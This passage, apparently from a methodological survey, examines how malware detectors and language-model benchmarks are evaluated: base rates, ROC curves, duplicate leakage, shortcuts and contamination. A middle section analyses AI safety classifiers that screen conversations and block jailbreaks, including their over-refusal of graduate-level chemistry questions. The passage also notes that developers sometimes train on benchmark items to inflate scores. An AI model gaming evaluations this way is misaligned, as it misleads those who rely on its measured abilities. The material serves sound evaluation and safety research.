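The rule does not restrict the share of malware in the training set. Increasing that share from 10% to 50% raised MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.53 on a test set with 10% malware. Missed malware samples fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

Axelsson showed that some measures mislead when one class is rare. Pendlebury and colleagues say their point is different, because the experiments they describe mislead whichever measure a paper reports. This seems too strong a claim about the proportions in a test set, since recall stayed constant in their own experiment as they removed goodware. If a paper tests on equal numbers of malware and goodware apps, readers can still work out precision at any base rate from recall and the false-positive rate, but not from F1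 alone.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more malware but also flags more goodware. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Neither measure depends on the proportion of malware in the test set, so the expected curve is the same whether the set is 90% malware or 0.1%.

This makes ROC curves convenient for comparing detectors tested on different proportions of malware, but it also means the curves contain no information about the base rate. If one app in a thousand is malware, a detector needs a false-positive rate below about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. Only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis then matters. The area under the curve, a popular summary, mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would use. Axelsson cut off his ROC plots at a false-positive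 rate of 5% for the weaker systems and 0.01% for the stronger ones.

A cautious detector that caught 80% of malware and flagged 0.01% of goodware would look worse than Drebin, whose published rates are 94% and 1%. On an ordinary ROC plot, the two points would be only about 0.01 apart horizontally, and Drebin's would be clearly higher. On a balanced test set, the cautious detector's F1 would be 0.89, against 0.96 for Drebin. But if one app in a thousand were malware, 89% of the apps the cautious detector flagged would be malware, against 9% for Drebin.

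A precision-recall curve makes this difference obvious if precision is calculated at a realistic base rate. A curve drawn from a balanced test set would show precisions of 99% and 99.99%, and the difference would again be hard to see. Researchers who have only balanced data can use the formula above to compute the curve for a realistic base rate.

### How common is Android malware?

Pendlebury and colleagues based their 10% on four estimates. A large company told them by confidential email that about 6% of Android apps were malware. A measurement study called AndRadar put the share at around 8%, and Google's security report for 2017 suggested 6% to 10%. AndroZoo's records of almost 8 million apps gave 18.8%. They describe 10% as a rough average, and also chose it because a smaller share would have left too few malware samples in each month. In the extended version of the study, they put AndroZoo's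 share at 16.3% in 2023 and warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark.

Tegegn and Rubin give a much lower figure, under 1% of the 2.5 million apps in Google's store, without naming a source. Yet they too test at 10% malware and call it a realistic estimate, citing TESSERACT. (Even the move from half malware to 10% lowered F1 by 19.7% on average in their tests.)

The estimates don't necessarily contradict each other, because they describe different collections. AndroZoo includes apps from Chinese markets such as Anzhi and AppChina as well as from Google's store. It also counts each app once, whereas a scanner on people's phones checks popular apps millions of times and obscure ones rarely. New submissions to a store probably contain a higher share of malware than the apps that remain after review. The right base rate for Android therefore depends on where the detector will be used.

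The effect of the disagreement can be estimated from the errors in TESSERACT's time-ordered test. The test period contained roughly 65,000 harmless apps and 7,200 malware samples, so Drebin's 965 false alarms and 3,851 misses correspond to a false-positive rate of about 1.5% and a recall of about 47%. If both stayed the same, its scores would be roughly these:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
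| 18.8% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 6% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Within the range of base rates given by TESSERACT's own sources, the choice of rate changes F1 by only a few points. But if only 1% of apps are malware, F1 drops by almost half, and three out of four alarms are false. A store screening 10,000 new apps a day would get nearly 150 false alarms from Drebin, more than the 80 apps that Miller estimates an average company can label by hand.

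The base rate can also change which of two versions of a detector performs better. At 10% malware, MaMaDroid does better after training on equal numbers of malware and goodware. At 1%, the same estimate gives this balanced version an F1 of about 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the version it replaced, because the balanced version's extra false alarms outweigh the extra malware it catches.

The customary 10% malware share is therefore reasonable as a shared convention, and much better than 50% or 86%. It doesn't support claims about Google's store if less than 1% of the apps there are malware. Papers could avoid most of the dispute by reporting recall and the false-positive rate, along with precision at malware shares of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

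### Classifiers that screen requests to AI systems

Companies that offer AI models run similar detectors, called misuse classifiers, on their users' conversations. A misuse classifier flags a conversation if the user seems to want help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon. Such requests are probably much rarer among conversations than malware is among apps, so false alarms matter even more.

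One example is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) covered the announcement. In a test on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts.

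FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the reported test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. Zero errors in 80 cases is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, about half of the alarms would be right at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but only about one in 420 would be right at 4%. The test result is compatible with both rates. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

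Anthropic has also run the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and reports that it performs well there. But when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic gives no count or rate for these errors, so outsiders can't compare them with the zero false positives in the test. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught its own red teamers, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, when they didn't know it was running. This is evidence about recall, but it doesn't show how often the classifier flags harmless conversations.

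Researchers can report results better even without access to real traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, used balanced test sets but also computed precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Where the service raised no false alarms, the formula would give a precision of 100% at any base rate, so *SITO* combines the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false-positive rate to get a cautious lower limit on precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor the behaviour of language models, also reports precision at a stated base rate.

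All these calculations assume pure label shift, under which a classifier's false-positive rate stays the same when it moves from the test to real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It describes Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level. A classifier can therefore have a low average false-positive rate across all users and still wrongly flag about one in four questions from research chemists. Larger classifiers generally did better on the chemistry questions, which suggests that limited understanding of the subject is part of the problem.

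*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several systems' overall refusal rates on real traffic in their first week of use. These rates are still informative because they include correct refusals, and so set an upper limit on the share of traffic that a classifier refuses wrongly. Measuring them doesn't require labeling any conversations. If a classifier refused 0.1% of traffic and 0.01% of traffic was harmful, at most a tenth of its refusals could be right.

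Adding a second check can greatly raise precision. Anthropic passes flagged conversations to a second step that summarises several of them together. This step recognised the Middle East conversations as harmless. A second check starts from a much higher base rate because the first has already removed most of the harmless cases. If one case in a thousand is harmful, two independent checks, each with Drebin's published rates, would raise precision from 9% to 90% and lower recall from 94% to 88%. But two classifiers trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent, since they will tend to misclassify the same harmless cases. Anthropic's second step had useful context that the first lacked.

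## Test items the model has already seen

Estimates of a detector's precision in use depend on its recall and false-positive rate on a test set. Both rates look better than they should if the test set contains copies of apps from the training data, because fitting the original can be enough for a classifier to label the copy correctly. Testing only on apps newer than the training data does not rule this out, since a malware developer can release a copy of an old app at any time.

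### How test items reach the training data

In the simplest case, a test file is identical to one in the training data. Most datasets name each app by its hash, a number computed from the file's contents, so whole-file copies are rare within a dataset but common between datasets. In *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) found that 1,229 of the 1,260 apps in Genome, an early malware collection, were also in the Drebin data. Two later collections, AMD and RmvDroid, share 2,618 apps, more than a quarter of the smaller one. A researcher who trains on AMD and tests on RmvDroid as an independent check is therefore testing partly on training data.

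When a developer repackages an app with a new icon or line of text, the file's hash changes but the program code stays the same, so comparing hashes doesn't find the copy. In the Drebin data, 128 samples share the same package name and the same dex file, which holds the compiled code. Even different dex files can give a detector the same features. In AMD's Mecor family, only 0.27% of samples share their dex file with another sample, but 97.58% share their sequence of opcodes, the elementary instructions in the code. Harmless apps have copies too, partly because online app builders assemble them from ready-made parts.

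Information can also leak without any copying if a researcher uses the whole dataset to choose or weight features before splitting it. Suppose 20 apps have random labels, and coin tosses decide which of 545,000 features (Drebin's number) each app has. On average, about one feature will match all 20 labels or their exact opposites by chance. A researcher who picks that feature and then splits the apps into ten for training and ten for testing will get a perfect test score from a meaningless feature. If the researcher split the apps first and used only the ten training apps to pick features, about 1,060 would fit those apps perfectly, but each would label only about half of the test apps correctly on average. Weighting strings by their rarity in the whole dataset also leaks information, though usually much less.

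Tuning on the test set is a more gradual form of the same mistake. Most classifiers have settings, such as the number of decision trees, that the researcher must choose. If 200 settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on a test set of 1,000 apps are independent, the best of them will score about 92.6% by luck. The errors usually overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a validation set, a third group of apps reserved for such choices. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, complain that Android papers often have none. They also reran a published detector with its recommended settings and five different random starting points. Its average F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, so picking the best run by its test score could add several points over the average run.

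A whole field can tune on the same data even if each researcher is careful. Tegegn and Rubin found that 37% of the 158 detector papers they reviewed use the Drebin malware, more than use any other collection. A newcomer who never looks at the test apps still builds on ideas that earlier researchers kept because they worked on those apps. The effect is hard to measure, but it is probably weaker than for a benchmark with one fixed test set, because most of these papers use separately drawn samples.

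### The arithmetic of duplicates

Let $d$ be the share of test items that have a copy in the training data. Let $A_{\text{copy}}$ be the detector's accuracy on those items and $A_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = d\,A_{\text{copy}} + (1-d)\,A_{\text{new}}$$

and it exceeds the accuracy on new items by

$$A - A_{\text{new}} = d\,(A_{\text{copy}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

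Take 1,000 malware samples, 400 of which have a copy in training. A detector that catches all 400 copies and 80% of the other 600 catches 880 in total. It scores 88%, eight points more than it deserves as a detector of new malware. The same calculation for other cases, with every copy caught, gives these scores:

| Accuracy on new items | 20% copies | 40% copies | 60% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
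| 80% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Duplicates raise the scores of weak detectors the most. A detector that is right 95% of the time on new items can gain at most five percentage points, however many copies the test contains. Its measured error rate can still be much too low. If 40% of the test items are copies and the detector classifies them all correctly, a 5% error rate on new items becomes 3% on the whole test.

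Zhao and colleagues use an equation of the same form for duplicates anywhere in a dataset, including those within one side of the split. Their $d$ is the share of surplus copies, $(|D|-|X|)/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of samples and $|X|$ the number of distinct ones. Duplicates within one side are not leakage, but they can change a score, because copies in the training set give some apps extra weight and copies in the test set count the same prediction several times.

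### How much did duplicates add to Android scores?

Alam and colleagues cite an earlier count, based on opcode sequences, in which only 50.65% of the original Drebin malware was unique. With duplicates removed, error rates were roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as high as on the full data, depending on the classifier, and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

That count allows a rough correction of Drebin's published detection rate. If half of the malware had exactly one duplicate and two thirds of the apps were used for training, about a third of the test malware had its duplicate in the training set. A detection rate of 94% would then correspond to about 91% on the rest of the test malware, assuming Drebin caught every sample whose duplicate it had trained on. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) measured a similar drop with other models. Removing exact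 duplicates from the Drebin data lowered the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.91 for models that use API calls, and from 0.94 to 0.90 for models that use permissions. These rates are still high, but the share of malware missed rose by more than half in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that duplicates have a marginal effect on measured performance. They compared pairs of datasets of equal size, one with duplicates removed and one sampled at random, and cross-validated Drebin's type of classifier on both. Every difference in score was below 1.32 points. On the Drebin malware, for example, removing apps with identical dex files reduced F1 from 0.968 to 0.957.

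This comparison probably understates the effect. In the dataset without duplicate dex files, about 27% of the malware still had duplicate feature vectors, compared with 57% in the random sample. If the effect is proportional to the share of duplicates, removing these too would have lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point. The test was also easy because it used random splits and equal numbers of malware and goodware. Accuracy on new items was already around 95%, so duplicates could not raise it much.

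Zhao and colleagues also trained on one part of each collection and tested on another part from which they had removed duplicates. Training sets without duplicates generally gave higher accuracy, by up to 2.45 points, and the researchers suggest that more varied malware makes better training data. But some of the duplicates in the other training sets could be copies of test apps, which would raise accuracy while the loss of variety lowered it. Duplicates made more difference when the task was to group malware into families without labels.

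Exact matching also misses near-copies. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) describes a filter that picks an app at random, removes every other app within a set distance of it, and repeats. The filter removed almost half of the malware and much less of the goodware, and most detectors scored lower on the filtered test set. If malware has more copies than goodware, duplicates tend to inflate recall more than they improve the false-positive rate.

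### When duplicates change the winner

Alam and colleagues found much larger effects in time-ordered tests. They used two datasets with about 10% malware and counted apps as duplicates if their feature vectors were identical. One dataset describes apps from 2019 to 2021 by Drebin's features, and they call it Drebin although it contains none of the original Drebin apps. The other, APIGraph, covers 2012 to 2018 and groups API calls with similar meanings into one feature.

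They trained six classifiers on the earlier apps, tuned each with the same budget of 200 trials, and tested them on the later apps. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines decision trees. The contrastive networks are neural networks that learn to place apps of the same class close together. These are the average F1 scores:

| | Drebin features, all apps | Drebin features, no duplicates | APIGraph, all apps | APIGraph, no duplicates |
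|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrastive network using family labels | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Plain neural network | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| XGBoost | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On APIGraph, duplicates raised most scores by three to seven points, but the support vector machine and XGBoost ranked first and second with or without them. On the data with Drebin's features, removing duplicates put XGBoost two points ahead of the contrastive network, which had led by 11. The network's score fell by 17 points and XGBoost's by only four.

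The difference seems to come from whether the classifiers agree about the apps that are repeated most. In November 2015, 190 of APIGraph's 488 malware samples had the same feature vector, and all the models did badly that month. A shared failure lowers every score but hardly affects the ranking. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malware samples with Drebin's features had the same vector, and the models disagreed. Alam and colleagues trained the plain neural network five times, changing only its random starting weights. Two of the five runs scored an F1 of about 0.94 that month, and the other three scored below 0.25. The month had at most 38 distinct malware samples, and one of them counted 348 times, so the score depended mostly on whether the model detected that one.

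So the 17-point loss should not be attributed entirely to leakage. In July 2020, the first test month, only 9.96% of the malware remained after Alam and colleagues removed repeats within the month, and 6.30% after they also removed copies of earlier apps. Most of the duplicates that month were therefore repeats within the test set. They also removed duplicates from the training data and retuned the models, and either step could have affected the ranking.

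A score that includes duplicates can measure how much malware a detector would stop, provided the test repeats apps as often as they occur in use. If phones really encounter 348 copies of one malicious app, a detector that catches all of them prevents a lot of harm, and a test that counts them once understates that benefit. But a simple list of known feature vectors would also catch those copies, as long as one of them was already on it, so the score is poor evidence that the detector recognises malware it has not seen. Zhao and colleagues advise removing duplicates unless a paper gives a convincing reason to keep them.

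### Leakage in other sciences

Researchers in many other fields have made the same mistakes. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in published work and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The count on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, rose to 648 papers in 30 fields in May 2024.

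They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. Most of the types have a counterpart in the Android work.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set at all | Scoring a detector on its own training apps |
| | Pre-processing both sets together | Weighting strings by their rarity in the whole collection |
| | Selecting features on both sets | Choosing the best of 545,000 features before the split |
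| | Duplicates in both sets | Repackaged apps |
| Illegitimate features | A feature that stands in for the answer | Using an antivirus verdict to predict a label based on antivirus verdicts |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Shuffling apps from different years |
| | Dependence between the two sets | Variants of one malware family on both sides |
| | Sampling bias | Malware and goodware from different periods |

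This is a broad use of the word, because sampling bias can occur without any information from the test set entering training. Many researchers would call it a separate fault.

Among the reviews that give both the number of papers examined and the number affected, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. In law it was 156 of 171, and in computer security, Arp's group found 22 of 30. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a later essay from the same project, calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. That seems likely, although the fields that have been searched may be the ones with the most obvious problems. The counts also don't show how much each score was inflated.

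Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect in research on predicting civil wars. They examined 12 papers and found leakage in four, all of which had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values with estimates based on the training and test data together. Two others reused the resulting dataset incorrectly, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. As with the contrastive network on Drebin's features, the leakage had helped some models much more than others, which changed the conclusion.

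### Contamination of language models

For language models, the equivalent of a duplicate app is a benchmark question that was already in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. The text developers collect from the web may include the benchmark's own files. It may also include blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. The question-and-answer data used to fine-tune a model after its main training may resemble the benchmark. Some developers also add benchmark items on purpose to raise their models' scores.

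*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) sorts contamination by how close the training text is to the test. Exact contamination is a verbatim copy, and semantic contamination is the same meaning in different words, much like a repackaged app. Domain-level contamination means training on other items from the same source, as when a model is trained on a random half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. By that standard, every malware detector tested on a random split is contaminated. Domain-level contamination matters for language models because people cite benchmark scores as evidence of general abilities such as mathematical reasoning, and training on closely matched questions weakens that evidence.

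*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly all major language models show significant contamination, of up to 91.8%. It also notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's outputs.

A high rate of contamination does not necessarily raise the score much. The formula for duplicates applies here too, so if a model would answer 95% of the questions correctly without having seen them, contamination can add at most five points. The gain may also be well below that limit, because a model may not memorise a question that appeared only once in its training data, among trillions of words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that larger models are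 more sensitive to contamination.

### Detecting contamination

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on compact models for robots and other devices, describes a two-part search. In the main training data, the developers look for documents that share sequences of five words or word fragments with a benchmark question. They give rare sequences more weight and check any pair whose overlap score exceeds 0.3. In the fine-tuning data, they look for reworded benchmark questions by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. They count a match only if the text has the same meaning as the benchmark item and tests the same thing.

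Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact text of a test item. According to the survey, this signal can disappear after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Another method, called TS-Guessing, hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. There are many possible wrong answers, so a model that reproduces the hidden one word for word has probably seen the question.

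These methods can suggest that a model has seen an item, but they do not measure how much this raised its score. To estimate that, researchers compare scores on old and new questions. A well-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. Some models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

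An easier method is to use only items published after the model's training data were collected. LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, did this with problems from programming contests, and one of DeepSeek's coding models scored much lower on problems published after the model's release. Such a drop suggests that the model had already seen the older problems, but the new ones may also be harder or cover different topics. Android tests that train detectors on older apps and test them on newer ones have the same weakness.

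*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each original question with a paraphrase of it. Both versions require the same skill, so a model that does better on the original has probably gained from seeing it. To find out how small an effect the method can detect, the researchers first applied it to models they had contaminated with a known number of test items. They then tested 47 publicly released models on benchmarks including GSM8K and MMLU.

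They divide the gain into a uniform part, which all models share, and a differential part, which varies between models. Suppose three models would score 80, 78 and 70 without contamination. If contamination adds five points to each, they score 85, 83 and 75, and their order is still correct. If it adds nine points to the second model and five to the others, the second model ranks first with 87. In the 47 models, contamination was largely uniform, so it inflated scores but rarely changed the ranking, and the method could detect the exceptions.

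This is the best recent evidence on how far contamination undermines comparisons between models, and it is fairly reassuring about rankings. It doesn't show that a model scoring 90% would solve 90% of new problems. It also covers released models as a group, so it may not hold for a particular model whose developer deliberately trained on test items. The Android results with Drebin's features show that comparisons can be much less reliable when some models gain much more than others.

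Paraphrases can leak too. If a model has learned the solution to a problem from a blog post, it may do better on both the original and the paraphrase, and the difference between the two scores would then understate the contamination. The survey cites experiments in which training on altered test items, with words masked or noise added, raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. Newly written problems such as GSM1k's are safer in this respect, but they are expensive to produce and lose this advantage once somebody puts them online.

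### What is harder than in the Android case

Anyone with access to AndroZoo can compare the feature vectors of training and test apps, remove the copies and train the detector again. Alam and colleagues did this for six classifiers on two datasets. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of a leading language model, and even if they could, they couldn't afford to retrain it without the suspect items. They depend on the developer to search the training data for test items, choose the threshold for a match and report the result.

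Copies are also harder to define for text than for apps. Two apps are duplicates for a detector if their vectors are equal, which a computer can check exactly, but there is no such test for text. An arithmetic problem rewritten with new names is clearly the same problem. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. Whether training on that version invalidates a score depends on whether the score is supposed to show that the model can apply a familiar method or find one for itself.

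## Scores earned by the wrong cue

Even if a researcher removes every duplicate, puts the apps in date order and tests on a realistic share of malware, the detector may still score well for the wrong reason. Training can pick up any difference between the malware and the goodware in a collection, including those created by how researchers gathered the apps. A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in a dataset but has nothing to do with the property being tested. The test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so the shortcut works there too and can't be detected from the score.

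### How an app's origin gives away its label

Researchers often get harmless apps (goodware) from one place and malware from another. Google's store is the obvious source of goodware, while malware may come from Chinese markets or from VirusShare, an archive of malicious files. Apps carry traces of where they came from. An app published in Google's store may link to its page there, while an app published in China, where most Google services are unavailable, includes other companies' code for maps, payments and notifications. These traces are harmless, but a training algorithm gives weight to any string that is common in one class and rare in the other.

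The mismatch can arise without anyone intending it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked at where AndroZoo's apps come from. About 80% of randomly drawn apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus engines flag come from Chinese markets. A rule that calls every app from a Chinese market malware would catch about 70% of this malware and wrongly flag at most roughly 20% of the goodware, without examining what any app does. Arp and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Drebin data.

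To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina. For a second dataset, they kept the same harmless apps but replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 from Google's store. They trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with those of Opseqs, which uses sequences of opcodes.

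| | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With Drebin's features, the share of malware missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards classifying an app as harmless. In 2022, Arp and colleagues took this as "indicating" that the classifier had learned to tell apps apart by origin, but they changed the word to "suggesting" in the 2024 version.

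The more cautious word is right for this experiment on its own, because the malware changed along with its source. Malware in Google's store has got past Google's checks, so it may be harder to detect. But an experiment in the paper's appendix makes that explanation less likely. Arp and colleagues trained and tested Drebin on one market at a time, taking both malware and goodware from that market. Recall was 84.6% for Google's store, 80.1% for Anzhi and 76.2% for AppChina. Malware from the Chinese markets is therefore not easy to detect in general. Drebin caught 96.4% of it when the goodware came from Google's store, but about 80% or less when the goodware came from the same Chinese market. The mismatch in origin seems to account for most of the difference.

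All these tests ignored dates, so the scores are probably too high even where both classes share a source.

### Eighteen splits without the known faults

Tegegn and Rubin investigated how much of their success the detectors would keep on a dataset with none of the known faults. They took both malware and goodware from Google's store and kept only the latest version of the app for each package name. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal verdicts fetched in January 2025, counting an app as malware if at least five engines flagged it and as goodware if none did. Each year had equal numbers of both. This left 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, which they divided into ten overlapping splits, each with two years of training data followed by two years of test data.

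A second collection used 35,754 malware samples from VirusShare. VirusShare has no harmless apps, so those came from AndroZoo, matched by year. This collection gave another eight splits in which the malware and the harmless apps still come from different sources.

The experiment used Drebin, MaMaDroid and four other detectors. RevealDroid counts an app's uses of Android functions and system calls. MalScan treats the app's functions as a social network and measures how central the sensitive ones are. InterpretDL turns the code's bytes into a grey image and classifies it, and DetectBERT applies a language model to the code. The table gives the six detectors' average results on the AndroZoo splits, where half of each test set is malware. The last column refers to a test of app size, described below.

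| Training years | Test years | F1 | Recall | Average precision of app size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013–2014 | 65.1% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| 2012–2013 | 2014–2015 | 70.6% | 63.6% | 45.4% |
| 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 | 75.0% | 65.9% | 46.5% |
| 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | 65.5% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 85.5% | 81.3% | 61.2% |
| 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 88.3% | 85.1% | 62.0% |
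| 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 87.5% | 83.5% | 52.6% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 79.0% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 53.8% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 91.9% | 86.6% | 48.3% |

Calling every app malware would score an F1 of 66.7% on these balanced test sets. The average detector scored lower in two of the ten splits. One of those two had the largest training set of any split, with 34,620 apps from 2014 and 2015. Detectors trained on it caught 74.9% of the malware in the first test year and 31.1% in the second.

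The choice of period affected scores more than the choice of detector. Average F1 varied by 28 points between periods, while in seven of the ten splits the standard deviation across detectors was below five points. A paper that tested a new detector on only one of these periods could have reported 65% or 93% without breaking any rule about dates or duplicates.

The detectors also tended to fail on the same apps. Tegegn and Rubin measured this by Jaccard similarity, the number of apps that both detectors got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong:

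$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two detectors' sets of errors. For Drebin and RevealDroid, $J$ was 72.9% in the split that used 2014 and 2015 for training. If both made equally many errors, each shared about 84% of its errors with the other. If two detectors had that split's average error rates and failed independently within each class, $J$ would be only about 26%. The errors of every pair overlapped substantially, so a vote among the detectors would correct few of them.

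Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the data determine the scores more than the features do. Shared errors don't prove that the detectors use shortcuts, because new malware unlike anything in the training data would produce the same pattern, and the detectors did tend to classify unfamiliar apps as harmless. The evidence for shortcuts comes from a classifier designed to have no understanding of apps.

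### A classifier that reads only names

This classifier, called SIM, records the package name of each class, or unit of code, defined in an app. For the class App.OrderBuzz.Cache, it records App.OrderBuzz. It then fits a linear support vector machine to the 1,000 names that best separate malware from goodware in the training data. A developer could rename every package without changing what the app does.

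Drebin was the best of the six detectors overall, and SIM's F1 averaged about five points below Drebin's across all the splits. On the AndroZoo split with training data from 2018 and 2019, SIM beat all six. The comparison may slightly favour SIM, because Tegegn and Rubin also limited Drebin to its 1,000 best features, whereas the original used roughly 545,000. Even so, a list of names did nearly as well as Drebin on this test, so the test is weak evidence that Drebin recognises malicious behaviour.

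How SIM does this is less clear. The collection has only one app per package name, so memorising the names of individual apps should help little. The useful names are probably those that several apps share, such as the names of advertising libraries, app-building kits or code that one developer reuses. Some of these could be quite informative, because the name of a library that shows intrusive adverts or collects private data is a fairly direct sign of what the app contains.

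Tegegn and Rubin tried an even cruder cue, the size of the app file. They scored it by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve traced by varying the size threshold. A random ordering scores about 50% when half of the apps are malware. Ranking apps by size scored an average of 51.6% on the AndroZoo splits, where both classes come from Google's store, and 72.3% on the VirusShare splits. Goodware averaged about 17 megabytes in both collections, while malware averaged 14.3 megabytes in AndroZoo and 7.3 in VirusShare.

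The real detectors did better on the VirusShare splits too, with an average recall of 85.0%, against 73.9% on AndroZoo. VirusShare's malware may be easier to detect for other reasons, so the difference in source may not explain the whole gain. But the results over time also suggest that the source contributed to it. Between the first and second test years, recall fell by 12.9 points on AndroZoo and by only 2.2 on VirusShare. A difference between two archives can persist while malware changes from year to year, so a detector that relies on the source will seem to age well even in a time-ordered test.

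The cleaning has drawbacks, which Tegegn and Rubin acknowledge. Keeping one app per package name can discard repackaged malware that reuses a legitimate app's name. Requiring that no engine flags the goodware removes harmless apps that set off a false alarm, and those may be the hard ones to classify. They dated apps by the time stamp on the code and had to drop apps with implausible dates, which some developers set deliberately. The resulting mix may differ from the apps that reach a phone or store. They also left out detectors that run the app, because most of the servers that the malware contacts no longer work.

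### Can a package name be a legitimate cue?

Some detectors use names on purpose. Sung, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Name2Pkg*, start from the idea that malware often has a package name that is random-looking or doesn't fit the name shown to the user. They trained a neural network on 50,184 harmless apps to predict the package name, one character at a time, from the app's displayed name. The suspicion score is the average surprise per character:

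$$S(a,p) = -\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{t=1}^{|p|} \log P(p_t \mid p_{<t}, a)$$

Here $a$ is the displayed name, $p$ is the package name, $|p|$ is its length and $p_t$ is its $t$-th character. The network flags an app if the score reaches a threshold set using other harmless apps. On apps collected by a South Korean bank, it caught 88.5% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the harmless apps. A version without access to the displayed name still caught 69.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the harmless apps.

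Package names therefore carry much information, at least in this collection. But the goodware dates from March to September 2023 and the malware from October 2023 to June 2025. Sung and colleagues admit that the different periods may help to separate the classes. MaMaDroid's original evaluation had the same fault.

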